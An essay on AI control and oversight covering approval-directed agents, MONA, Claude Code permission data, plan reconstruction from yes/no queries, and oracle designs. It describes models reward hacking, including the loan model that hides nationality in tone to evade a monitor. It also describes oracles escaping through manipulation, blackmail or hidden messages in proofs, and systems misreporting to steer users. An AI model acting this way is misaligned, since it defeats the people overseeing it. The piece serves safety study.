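X is the state of the controlled system before the controller acts. Its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about that state in bits. If X′ is the state afterwards, then ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the uncertainty the action removes. ΔH_closed is the amount removed by a controller that looks at the state first. ΔH_open is the most any controller could remove without looking. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by the same pair, specifies that this maximum covers every possible starting distribution. C is the controller's choice of action, and I(X; C) is the information this choice carries about the state, which is zero if the controller acts without looking. Each bit gathered by looking therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

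Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a two-state system and a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. Suppose a gatehouse lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and one button flips it. A keeper who wants it off and presses without looking achieves nothing, because the lamp is still as likely to be on as off. A keeper who looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off. If fog makes the keeper misjudge the lamp one time in ten, looking provides 0.53 bits, and pressing whenever the lamp seems to be on removes the same amount of uncertainty. With a separate "off" button, the keeper could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without looking.

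The choice among the sluice's three gate positions can carry at most 1.58 bits about the river, even if the gauge has a thousand levels. The theorem covers a single action, as its restatement in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear. A loop that rereads the gauge and resets the gate every hour can therefore gain up to 1.58 bits each time.

Removing uncertainty does not necessarily prevent harm, since the outcome that becomes certain may be that a town floods. Touchette and Lloyd claim only that control requires the ability to limit entropy, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to a wider class of cost functions. The theorem suggests withholding the results of earlier advice from the system as a safeguard, so that it can never do better than the open-loop figure.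 This is hard to keep up in conversation, because someone who asks "what do I do now that the water is in the high street?" is also telling the system the current state of the flood.

### From human hands to robots

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, a designer called Jackson Greathouse Fall volunteered to take the role of the `move_gate` line in such a loop. He told GPT-4 that it was HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI with $100 and the single goal of making as much money as possible. He offered to "act as a liaison between you and the physical world" (Fortune, 2023). He ruled out anything illegal and any manual labour, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*. GPT-4 first suggested a website that would earn commission on sustainable products.

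Fall told Mercury, a company that publishes a business magazine, that he had meant to follow the model's instructions as closely as he could. He had first asked for a ruthless robot with no moral compass, and the model declined, so his offer to act for it did not override its training. By 19 March he had more than 96,000 Twitter followers, up from fewer than 4,000 a few weeks earlier, but Futurism reported that the business did not work out. Following a system's every instruction gives it a lot of influence over what a person does but does not make it more competent.

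In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), trained scientists played Fall's role. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to make a standard laboratory method for copying DNA more efficient. For one of the method's two stages, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants in each of five rounds. The scientists tested the variants, and the best results went into the next prompt. The prompts' wording stayed the same throughout, and people gave no input beyond clarifying questions.

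The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting material. The feedback loop accounts for only a small part of this gain. Five rounds of it improved the first stage 2.6-fold. For the other stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 changes at once, without seeing any results, and the scientists tried them all. The best one improved that stage 36-fold. One stage may have had more room for improvement than the other, so this is not a fair comparison of closed and open loops, but it does show that a person can get a lot from a single batch of suggestions and a good test. The feedback was also noisy, because the scientists measured each variant only once during the search. When they retested the eight best from the first stage, many did less well, although one from the fifth round held up.

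Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described how GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots ran the rest, and the laboratory sent the data back to GPT-5, which designed the next round. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier result. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, adds that the amount of protein per litre rose by 27 per cent.

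It is difficult to tell how much of this came from the feedback, because OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers. GPT-5 set the record three rounds later, and for small reaction volumes, many of its proposals beat the previous best as soon as it had these resources. The result covers one protein and one production system. People were also still improving the protocols and handling the reagents.

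The scale had changed, though. The scientists in the earlier project carried out 57 proposals during the search and could easily have refused any of them. Reviewing each of the 36,000 mixtures for one minute would take a person 600 hours. This hardly matters for mixtures in a plastic plate, because a bad one produces little protein and does no other harm. If the actions could do harm, the obvious response to worries about the loop would be to add a line before `move_gate` that requests a person's permission.

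### Choosing what the overseer would approve

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents alignment researcher Paul Christiano's design for an agent that chooses actions by predicted human approval. For each possible action, the agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate anything in practice. If a question-answering system can predict how he would probably respond after a few hours' thought, a short program can turn that system into an agent by asking it about every possible action and carrying out the one with the highest predicted rating.

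Arthur should do only what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits the quality of his decisions. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects the mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but he does not scheme towards a distorted version of what Hugh wants.

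The ratings still need to be chosen carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to whichever choice is actually best and a 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0 for a collapse, 1 for a safe crossing and 0.995 for turning back, Arthur turns back, because driving across still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

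Christiano also notes that an agent built from parts that each do what Hugh approves of may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He counts this as an advantage, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that approving each step will keep a person in charge. For example, at eight o'clock the sluice system might recommend moving the town's gauge uphill for maintenance, and at midnight it might recommend shutting the gate because the gauge reads low. The keeper might reasonably approve both, even though the gauge may read low only because it was moved.

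### Training on approval alone

A system is more likely to produce such a sequence if its training rewarded the outcome of each whole night, as measured by the gauge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to train without that reward. It aims to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

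Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[rewards at all later steps]

MONA replaces the second term:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what it leads to. Moving the gauge would then earn a reward only if the overseer could see a good reason to move it. Low readings at midnight would add nothing to the score for the eight o'clock advice. Farquhar and colleagues use the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for forecasts to prove that, under MONA, the system has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It does have an incentive to control the approval it gets for the current step, for instance by misleading the person who gives it.

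They tested the method in three settings, using the same rewards for both kinds of training.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them | Lower measured reward, but code that did better on separate, thorough tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Rewrites that hid the nationality in their tone | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
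| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | A box in front of the camera, so that two boxes could score | One box in the hole |

The loan task shows how little step-by-step monitoring may catch. A second AI model read every rewritten application and penalised any mention of nationality, but found almost nothing to penalise. Yet the model rewrote two applications differently when only the applicant's nationality differed. Both applicants earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year. The Welsh applicant's summary called this a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English applicant's warned that it left very little to live on. The model had learned to pass information to itself through the tone of the summary, and a human checking both summaries would have noticed nothing wrong with either.

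These experiments are small. Two have only two steps, and the third is a simple grid. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at the problems for training to show much improvement. The results are still fairly strong evidence for the narrow claim that this kind of cheating comes from optimising across steps, because the two methods differed in little else.

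The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the approval came from having a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish the job and scoring its decision. The model went back to hiding the nationality in its summaries, this time to steer the copy. Overseers will be tempted to use results this way because results are good evidence of quality. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, treats the range of approval methods between pure prediction and full dependence on outcomes as an open problem.

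MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, so developers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Like Christiano's design, MONA can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer does not recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so a system trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

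### How people use the approve button

Christiano's Hugh can think for hours about each action, but users of Claude Code may see dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the requests, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

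The August article also reports a better test. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic ran the same commands past the auto mode classifier, and the published counts imply this breakdown:

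| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised this to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic was using these figures to justify making auto mode the default for several of its plans, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. In the earlier article, the classifier did worse on real cases, missing 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve more than half of them. Under auto mode, the `ask permission` line usually calls another model, and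 Claude Code resumes asking the user only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

People pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have changed their minds rather than spotted a danger, but they were still exercising a choice. A plan comes before the work starts and is usually short enough to read, but it leaves out most of what the agent will do, because the agent picks its response to each error message when the message appears. The user has approved something like the ten-entry list, and the loop then fills in a policy as it runs.

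Some users deal with this by watching the work and stepping in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted more often. Interrupting could work well with something that changes slowly, such as a river, but it doesn't help with a command that deletes a database in under a second.

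## Whether a plan can be assembled from factual answers

A developer worried about these risks could make the system refuse requests for plans, programs and policies, and answer only questions about how things are or what would happen. The system would then refuse to tell the keeper where to set the gate, but would still say whether the town will flood if the gate is left half open. This rule achieves little if the keeper can rebuild the refused plan from the permitted answers. Complexity theory, the study of how much work computing problems take, has a standard result on when that is possible.

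### From yes or no to a solution

The textbook case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The *decision problem* asks whether any choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. The *search problem* asks for such a choice. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal could each watch the sluice tonight, and write a, b and c for the statements that each is on duty. The rules for the roster are

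(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬c ∨ a)

Somebody has to be there, either Ann or Ben. Ben works only if Cal does, and Cal works only if Ann does.

A machine that solves only the decision problem never names a roster, but its yes-or-no answers can be used to find one. The first question is whether any roster obeys the rules, and the answer is yes. The second is whether any does with Ann off duty. The answer is no, because that would require Ben, who requires Cal, who requires Ann. So Ann must be on duty. The third is whether any roster works with Ann on and Ben off, and the fourth is whether one still works with Cal off as well. Both answers are yes, so the four answers together give a valid roster in which Ann works alone.

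Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, proves that the method works for every formula. Each answer settles one variable, and some solution always agrees with the variables settled so far. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but 101 questions are enough to find one that works, if one exists. Computer scientists call this a *search-to-decision reduction*. It relies on the fact that a question about a formula reduces to the same question about two shorter formulas, one with the first variable set to true and the other with it set to false. Hemaspaandra (2019), in *The Power of Self-Reducibility*, traces this property to work by Schnorr and by Meyer and Paterson in the 1970s.

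The reduction works for all NP-complete problems, which are the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. But in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1991) constructed a problem with easily checked solutions that has no efficient reduction if an unproven assumption, which they consider natural, is true.

Factoring is a more familiar warning. As Hadzilacos explains, a fast test can tell whether a number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them, and much of cryptography depends on nobody finding one. A "yes" from that test reveals almost nothing about what the factors are. The protection disappears if the machine also answers whether a number has a factor in a given range. For 8,633, it answers no for 2 to 50, no for 2 to 75, and yes for 2 to 90. A few more questions lead to 89, and 8,633 is 89 × 97.

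Planning resembles SAT closely enough that software has long converted planning problems into SAT problems. Kautz and Selman proposed this in 1992, according to *Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021). The software writes the question "Does a plan of length n exist?" as a formula, with a variable for each fact about the world at each step. An assignment that makes the formula true describes the states the world would pass through, and the software can read the plan from the changes between them. The formulas can become enormous in the worst case, but most practical planning problems have plans short enough to keep the formulas manageable.

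### Ten hours, 59,049 plans

A fixed plan for a ten-hour night assigns one of three gate settings to each hour, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans. A plan succeeds if neither the town nor the farms flood before morning. If the system answers only consequence queries, each about one complete plan, the keeper may have to ask about all 59,049, because the last one could be the only success, or there might be none.

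The keeper does much better with the question "Does any successful plan begin this way?" Write S(p) for the statement that some successful plan begins with the settings p. Then

S(p) = S(p, shut) ∨ S(p, half open) ∨ S(p, fully open)

which is the property that made SAT easy to take apart, with three branches instead of two. The keeper first asks whether any successful plan exists. For each hour, the keeper then asks about "shut" and, if the answer is no, "half open". If that is also a no, the setting must be fully open, and there is no need to ask. That makes at most 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 questions.

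Halving the list is faster still. The keeper numbers the plans from 1 to 59,049 and asks whether any succeeds, then whether any of the first 29,525 does. Either answer leaves about half the list. After 16 such questions one plan is left, which makes 17 questions in total.

| What the keeper may ask | Most questions needed |
|---|---|
| "What would this plan do?" | 59,049 |
| "Does any successful plan begin this way?" | 21 |
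| "Is there a successful plan in this part of the list?" | 17 |
| "Which plan should I follow?" | 1 |

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, found a similar gap in the number of questions a learner needs to identify an unknown set. If each question can test only one of N candidates, an opponent who keeps saying no for as long as possible can force N − 1 questions. If the learner may propose any set, and gets a counterexample to each wrong guess, about log₂ N guesses are enough. The difference comes from how much information each answer gives. Picking out one plan from 59,049 takes nearly 16 bits, and a question that splits the candidates in half gives almost a full bit. If only one plan succeeds, asking about a single plan gives about 0.0003 bits, because the answer is nearly always that it fails.

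Yes/no answers are also enough to find the best plan, not just an acceptable one. Hadzilacos describes doing this for the travelling salesman, who wants the cheapest tour of a set of cities and can find its cost by repeatedly asking whether any tour costs less than a given amount. If a town flood counts as 10 and a farm flood as 3, the expected harm of a night lies between 0 and 13. Eleven questions of the form "Does any plan have an expected harm of at most 4.50?" find the lowest achievable figure, rounded up to the next hundredth, and 16 more find a plan that achieves it, so 27 yes/no answers give the argmax that a plan query would return.

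These counts assume that the system answers truthfully and that the test of success stays fixed. If the keeper asks only whether a plan would "go well", the system might apply a lenient standard to the first question and a strict one to the next. It could then say that a plan can succeed but reject all three ways of continuing it.

The last assumption is that nobody looks at the river during the night. A plan that responds to the gauge is a policy, and there are vastly more policies than fixed plans, but this is a weak obstacle. Each hour, the keeper can ask whether, given the readings so far, any rule for the remaining hours would guarantee success if the gate starts shut, and then ask the same for half open. If a guarantee exists at the start of the night, these two questions an hour are enough to keep it.

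### "Does any plan exist?" and "What would this plan do?"

The proof for SAT counts each answer as one unit of time, however long the machine takes to produce it, so the count leaves out the search behind each answer. To determine whether any successful plan begins with the gate shut for two hours, the sluice system must examine up to 6,561 ways to finish the night, or find a shortcut that gives the same result. The question is phrased as a factual query, but answering it correctly takes most of the computation needed to produce a plan, even though the system doesn't output one.

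To answer "What would this plan do?", the system has to forecast the results of only one plan. It doesn't have to compare that plan with others, and someone else has to think of the next candidate. If the keeper asks 40 such questions, the system examines 40 plans. A rule that permits only questions about the consequences of named actions therefore limits the search to what the askers do themselves, while a rule that permits every yes/no question blocks very little.

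A filter for the second rule can't just check that a question names an action, since "Is half open the best setting?" names one, but answering it still requires a search. Answers that are harmless individually can also be combined into something the system was meant to withhold.

How much the second rule withholds depends on what makes the task hard. Consequence queries don't help someone solve a Rubik's Cube, because predicting the result of a series of turns is already easy. But someone who could ask questions like "Can it be solved in 19 more turns from here?" after each possible turn would need at most 341 questions to solve it. When the task is choosing one gate setting for one night, nearly all of the system's value lies in the forecasts, which the rule allows. Once the keeper has the three numbers, comparing them is trivial. The rule is most restrictive when nobody can think of a good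 candidate to ask about, which is also when a plan from a wide search would be hardest for people to judge.

### Automation, good guesses and unreliable answers

A keeper who types one question a minute would need 41 days to ask about all 59,049 plans. A short program asking ten a second would finish in under 100 minutes, and developers do put predictors inside scaffolds of this sort. The rule therefore limits search only through the time and money it takes. That limit still matters for something like the Cube, where trying every series of 20 turns at a billion a second would take 400 million years.

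The program also doesn't need to try every plan. A consequence query returns more than success or failure, and the details help the asker work out how the river behaves. If the level at the end of each hour depends only on the hour, the level at its start and the gate setting, there are 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 cases to ask about. With those answers in a table, the keeper can predict the outcome of all 59,049 plans without asking the system again, and can find the best one by working backwards from morning.

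Verma and colleagues automated a more general form of this. Their module asks a robot what would happen if it followed a given plan, then uses the replies to reconstruct the robot's model of what each action requires and changes. Two actions and five basic facts allow more than 280 million such models. To avoid testing each one, the module starts with models that leave out most of the detail. When the robot's reply contradicts one of these, the module also rules out every more detailed version of it, three at the next level, nine at the one after, and so on. The module never asks for a plan, but anyone who has the finished model can use it to make one. This works because the robot's actions follow a few regular rules, and a market or a court case is much harder to reduce to such rules.

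People can also find a plan that works by checking a few well-chosen candidates. Only 57 of the 59,049 plans change the gate setting at most once, and an experienced keeper would probably start with those. If 5 per cent of all plans succeed, even 45 chosen at random have a 90 per cent chance of including one that does. In cases like this, a ban on plan queries is mostly an inconvenience.

The remaining difficulty for the asker is that successful plans may be rare, and a system can be highly accurate overall but useless for finding them. If only one plan succeeds, a system that always replies "it fails" is right on 99.998 per cent of plans. Wrongly reporting success is worse. Suppose ten plans succeed, and the system wrongly reports success for one failing plan in a thousand. A program that asks about every plan will collect about 69 reports of success, of which 59 are false. A keeper who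 asks about five sensible plans has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrongly told that one will succeed.

Existence questions have their own weakness. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of problems that are easy on most inputs, points out that halving fails if the errors cluster around the solution. Suppose the sluice system errs only when the part of the list it is asked about ends within 500 places of the first successful plan. The early answers are correct, but the later ones can be wrong, so the keeper may finish with a plan up to 500 places from the first successful one. Plans that close together on an alphabetical list usually share their first few settings and differ in the rest, so the keeper learns roughly which settings to use early in the night but not which to use later.

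The survey describes a fix by Ben-David and colleagues that uses a separate question for each part of the solution. In the keeper's case, one question would be whether a successful plan has the gate shut in the seventh hour. If several plans succeed, the answers could combine settings from different plans, so the method adds random conditions until probably only one plan qualifies. The method still needs a system that is wrong on fewer than about one question in m², where m is the length of the solution in bits. For a 20-bit plan, that is one in 400.

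At least the keeper can test the result by asking what the finished plan would do. A mistaken "no" is harder to catch, because the successful plan could be anywhere in the rejected half. A "yes" is easy to prove by producing a plan. *The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes a genie that can answer only by pointing people to ordinary evidence they can check for themselves. A ban on plan queries would let the system answer "yes" but not show the plan, which is the most convincing evidence for that answer.

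### Does it matter who searches?

The best argument for having the keeper do the searching, even if the keeper could end up with the same plan either way, is that the keeper's search uses an objective the keeper can inspect. A program that scores plans has a line that counts a town flood as 10 and a farm flood as 3. A farmer who objects can point to that line and ask for a different number. In a trained model, whatever ranks one plan above another may be spread over billions of weights.

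The difference matters most when many plans pass the test, because a system that does the searching may pick a working plan that also serves some other purpose. *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post about getting useful work out of an untrustworthy system, is motivated by this worry. Say 100 of the 59,049 plans succeed, and the system favours one that leaves a neighbouring village short of water. In reply to a plan query, it can name that one. The keeper checks for floods, finds none and follows the plan.

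Halving does better here than its 17 questions suggest. If every answer is true, the keeper always arrives at the first successful plan on the list. The system does all the searching but does not influence which successful plan is found, because the keeper chose the order of the list. But by falsely answering "no" about parts of the list that contain a success, the system could steer the keeper to a particular successful plan, which would pass the final check because it does prevent flooding. A keeper who suspected this and tried a plan at random from the whole list would have a 1 in 590 chance of picking a successful one.

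Under a consequence-only rule, a system would have to misreport what particular plans do to steer the keeper. The keeper can check these claims about the river against the logbook, another model, or what happens the next morning. The claim "No plan in this half succeeds" is harder to check because it covers thousands of plans, and nobody will ever carry out more than a few.

But an objective that the keeper can inspect may still be a bad one. A program that tries all 59,049 plans and keeps the one with the driest town will open the gate fully and flood the farms, just as the planner did when it took "Keep the town dry" literally. It will also favor plans whose forecasts are too optimistic. Searching hard for the wrong objective does the same damage whether the program or the planner does it, so the consequence-only rule protects much better against purposes hidden in the system than against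 the asker's own omissions.

Assembling a plan by hand from factual answers also keeps the search small. A keeper who has compared a dozen plans knows some of the drawbacks of the alternatives and is more likely to notice when a forecast looks wrong. Most of these benefits are lost if the keeper asks the same AI to write a program that asks the questions. Anyone could still read the objective in the code, but the AI would have chosen it, and someone would have to check it.

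## Designs that limit what may be asked or answered

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, whose 2012 paper defined oracles, thought it safer to ask an oracle narrow technical questions than broad ones about people and society. It needs a detailed model of human behaviour to answer the broad ones, and it could use the same model to manipulate its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) draws on that paper to describe how an oracle might escape confinement. It could use social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail or bribery, or give answers whose subtle effects on the world eventually lead to its release.

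The advice requires no extra resources and works with any system, but it sorts questions by topic, which doesn't reliably separate plan queries from factual ones. "Where should we set the gate tonight?" is a plan query even though it is narrow and technical, while "How many farmers would sell their land?" is a factual query about people. Wentworth's garage fusion generator, which turned out to be easy to make into a bomb, was also the answer to a narrow technical question. The advice also depends on everyone with access to the oracle following it consistently. Later designs try to change what an oracle can gain from its answers, or which answers it can give.

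### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a deliberately gloomy assumption. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would get it released, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle will always give that output. If its operators switched it off before anyone read its answers, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but no reason to be useful either. Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids both problems. At the sluice it would work like this:

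1. The keeper asks for a number that a machine can measure later, such as tomorrow's highest water level, F.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the keeper read the answer.

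The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle expects the highest score when it reports its true expectation. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. The oracle therefore does best by answering

o = E[F | erasure]

the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. It earns nothing from a reader, so it gains nothing by influencing one.

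The oracle avoids self-fulfilling forecasts by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. It would give a 5 per cent chance of failure for the bank whose depositors panic at any forecast above 50 per cent, because an unread forecast cannot start a run. It can also answer the keeper who opens the gate after any flood forecast above 25 per cent, even though no forecast would be accurate once the keeper had read it. The oracle would say 40 per cent, which is the risk with the gate left shut.

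The drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the first company made 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. When people did see it, each company made 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. Training reduced the error to zero only for unread answers. For the first company, a perfectly trained oracle predicts 25, but the company makes 32.5 once people see the prediction. An investor who took such predictions literally would underestimate the profits of every company except the one that makes nothing.

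Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased and the keeper asks one question a night, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes 274 years. Training on old river records first would help a lot. The keeper also has to do without the forecast on erased nights, even in bad weather, and must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict what the keeper would do after reading the second one's answer.

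### Whether it can handle a plan

The counterfactual oracle is built for factual queries. It can also answer consequence queries, but only if somebody is willing to carry out the action. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise there is no result to score. If the keeper asks how high the water will rise with the gate fully open, a machine must open the gate fully on erased nights, even if this floods the farms. Nobody could responsibly ask what would happen if they cut the levee, even though people would want to know the consequences of such an action in advance.

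Plan queries are harder still. If nobody reads a plan, nobody carries it out, so it has no result. A program that never runs has no result either. There seem to be three ways around this.

The machine could follow the plan itself on erased nights and score the outcome. But the design relied on unread answers having no effect on F, and these answers would affect it, which makes the oracle an agent on those nights. It still has no incentive to mislead the keeper, because it gets no reward when the keeper reads the plan. But if its objective leaves out the village on the far bank, it will recommend flooding the village. If it is as intelligent as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, it might also find a plan that frees the oracle when the machine carries it out.

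The keeper could instead ask which setting a panel of flood engineers would choose. On erased nights, the engineers meet and choose a setting without seeing the oracle's answer, and the machine compares their choice with that answer. This turns the plan query into a factual query about experts, so the protection still works. The oracle can't choose better settings than the engineers would, but they only have to meet on one night in a hundred.

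The keeper could instead ask the oracle what each of the three settings would lead to, then compare the answers. Only one setting can be tested on an erased night, so the machine would pick one at random and score only the answer for that setting. This works for three settings, but for the 59,049 ten-hour plans it would take far too many erased nights, unless the oracle learned enough from some plans to predict the rest.

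### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, does accept plan queries. People prepare a list of answers that they believe are safe to read, and the oracle picks one. They then act on it, see what happens, and reward the oracle for the result. If the list contains stocks and the question is which will do best next week, the reward could be

R = (m − r) / (m − 1)

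where m is the length of the list and r is the chosen stock's final rank. The best stock earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

A choice among m answers carries at most log₂ m bits. This puts the kinds of request on a common scale:

| What is on the list | Number of answers | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no | 2 | 1 |
| The three gate settings | 3 | 1.6 |
| Every rule that gives a setting for each of five river levels | 243 | 7.9 |
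| Every fixed plan for a ten-hour night | 59,049 | 15.8 |
| Every rule for that night that uses the full history of readings | 3 to the power of 12,207,030 | about 19 million |

People can easily list and check the possible settings of a single gate. They can't do the same for all possible policies or programs, but engineers can write a few in advance and ask the AI only which to use. Choosing among eight tested controllers takes three bits. Because people must invent the options, this design can't give them a plan they hadn't already thought of.

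The oracle has outcome selection within the list, and it has effective control if people follow its answers. Even a one-bit answer can lead to a flooded village if one of the two options is "cut the levee". The protection comes from people checking every entry beforehand. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest estimating the shortest message that could be dangerous and allowing anything shorter, but that replaces the check with a guess about how little text it takes to manipulate someone. Both versions protect mainly against an oracle that tries to escape, and much less against bad advice.

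Because people read the answer before the oracle gets its reward, self-fulfilling answers become possible again. An oracle that names a stock can push up that stock's price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Some questions also need a comparison. If the oracle recommends a research project, for example, they suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out. The judgement of how well each project turned out can be entirely subjective, so the oracle might learn to pick projects that impress the judges.

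Several short answers can add up to a long one. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit when somebody read it. The same could happen with one oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer, and people to check each sub-answer before asking for the next. The keeper's nightly choice among three settings meets this condition if the reward arrives each morning and later nights don't count.

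### Imagined worlds and mathematical proofs

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Koen Holtman describes a system that learns a model of the real world. Its designers specify changes that turn this into a model of an imaginary world. The system finds the best action in the imaginary world and performs that action in the real one. Holtman uses this method for an emergency stop button and a version of the counterfactual oracle, among other things. The planner described earlier, which assumes that its user will follow every step, works in much the same way.

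An action in an imaginary world has imaginary results that the system can score, unlike an unread plan, so the method can handle plans and policies. However, the system still controls the outcome, and the designers remove only the incentives they thought of. Its answers are also somewhat worse whenever the imaginary world differs from the real one in a way that affects the plan.

Oracles limited to mathematics give up much more. Arbital describes one that searches for proofs from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple program checks each proof, and people learn only whether one passed. If the axioms are consistent and the checker works, the oracle can't get a false statement accepted. It can still choose to withhold a proof of a provable statement, so it has at most one bit of choice per question. If people read the proofs, a 1,000-line proof with two equivalent ways to write each line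 gives the oracle 1,000 bits of choice, enough to hide a message.

Such an oracle could confirm that a gate controller meets its specification, with the limits described earlier. Arbital's entry says it is hard to think of a theorem for which knowing only that it is provable would do much to make the world safer. Asking for more than a yes reintroduces other kinds of request. For example, a proof that some program under 100 lines long meets a specification may well contain the program, in which case the keeper has effectively asked for code.

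### Scientist AI and its problem with plans

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that already has dangerous goals, and try to make those goals harmless. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose training a system that never acquires such goals. Their Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. Its answers are probabilities, and each question goes to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions.

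This design is well suited to questions about facts and consequences. It can also help with experiments, which are a kind of plan. A separate generator would propose experiments, favouring those likely to reveal most about which theory is right, and people would carry them out. The objective is to gain information, which is narrower than most goals. But an informative experiment can still be dangerous or unethical, so Bengio and colleagues would have the Scientist AI check each proposal.

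They concede that asking for action plans could bring back a degree of agency, even though nobody gave the system a reward. One of their worries is that sampling probable plans might act like maximising a reward. A predictor can produce a plan by answering a question such as "Given that the town stayed dry, where was the gate?" If the three settings are equally likely beforehand and past keepers chose them without regard to the weather, then

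P(setting | dry) = P(dry | do(setting)) / sum of the same term over all three settings
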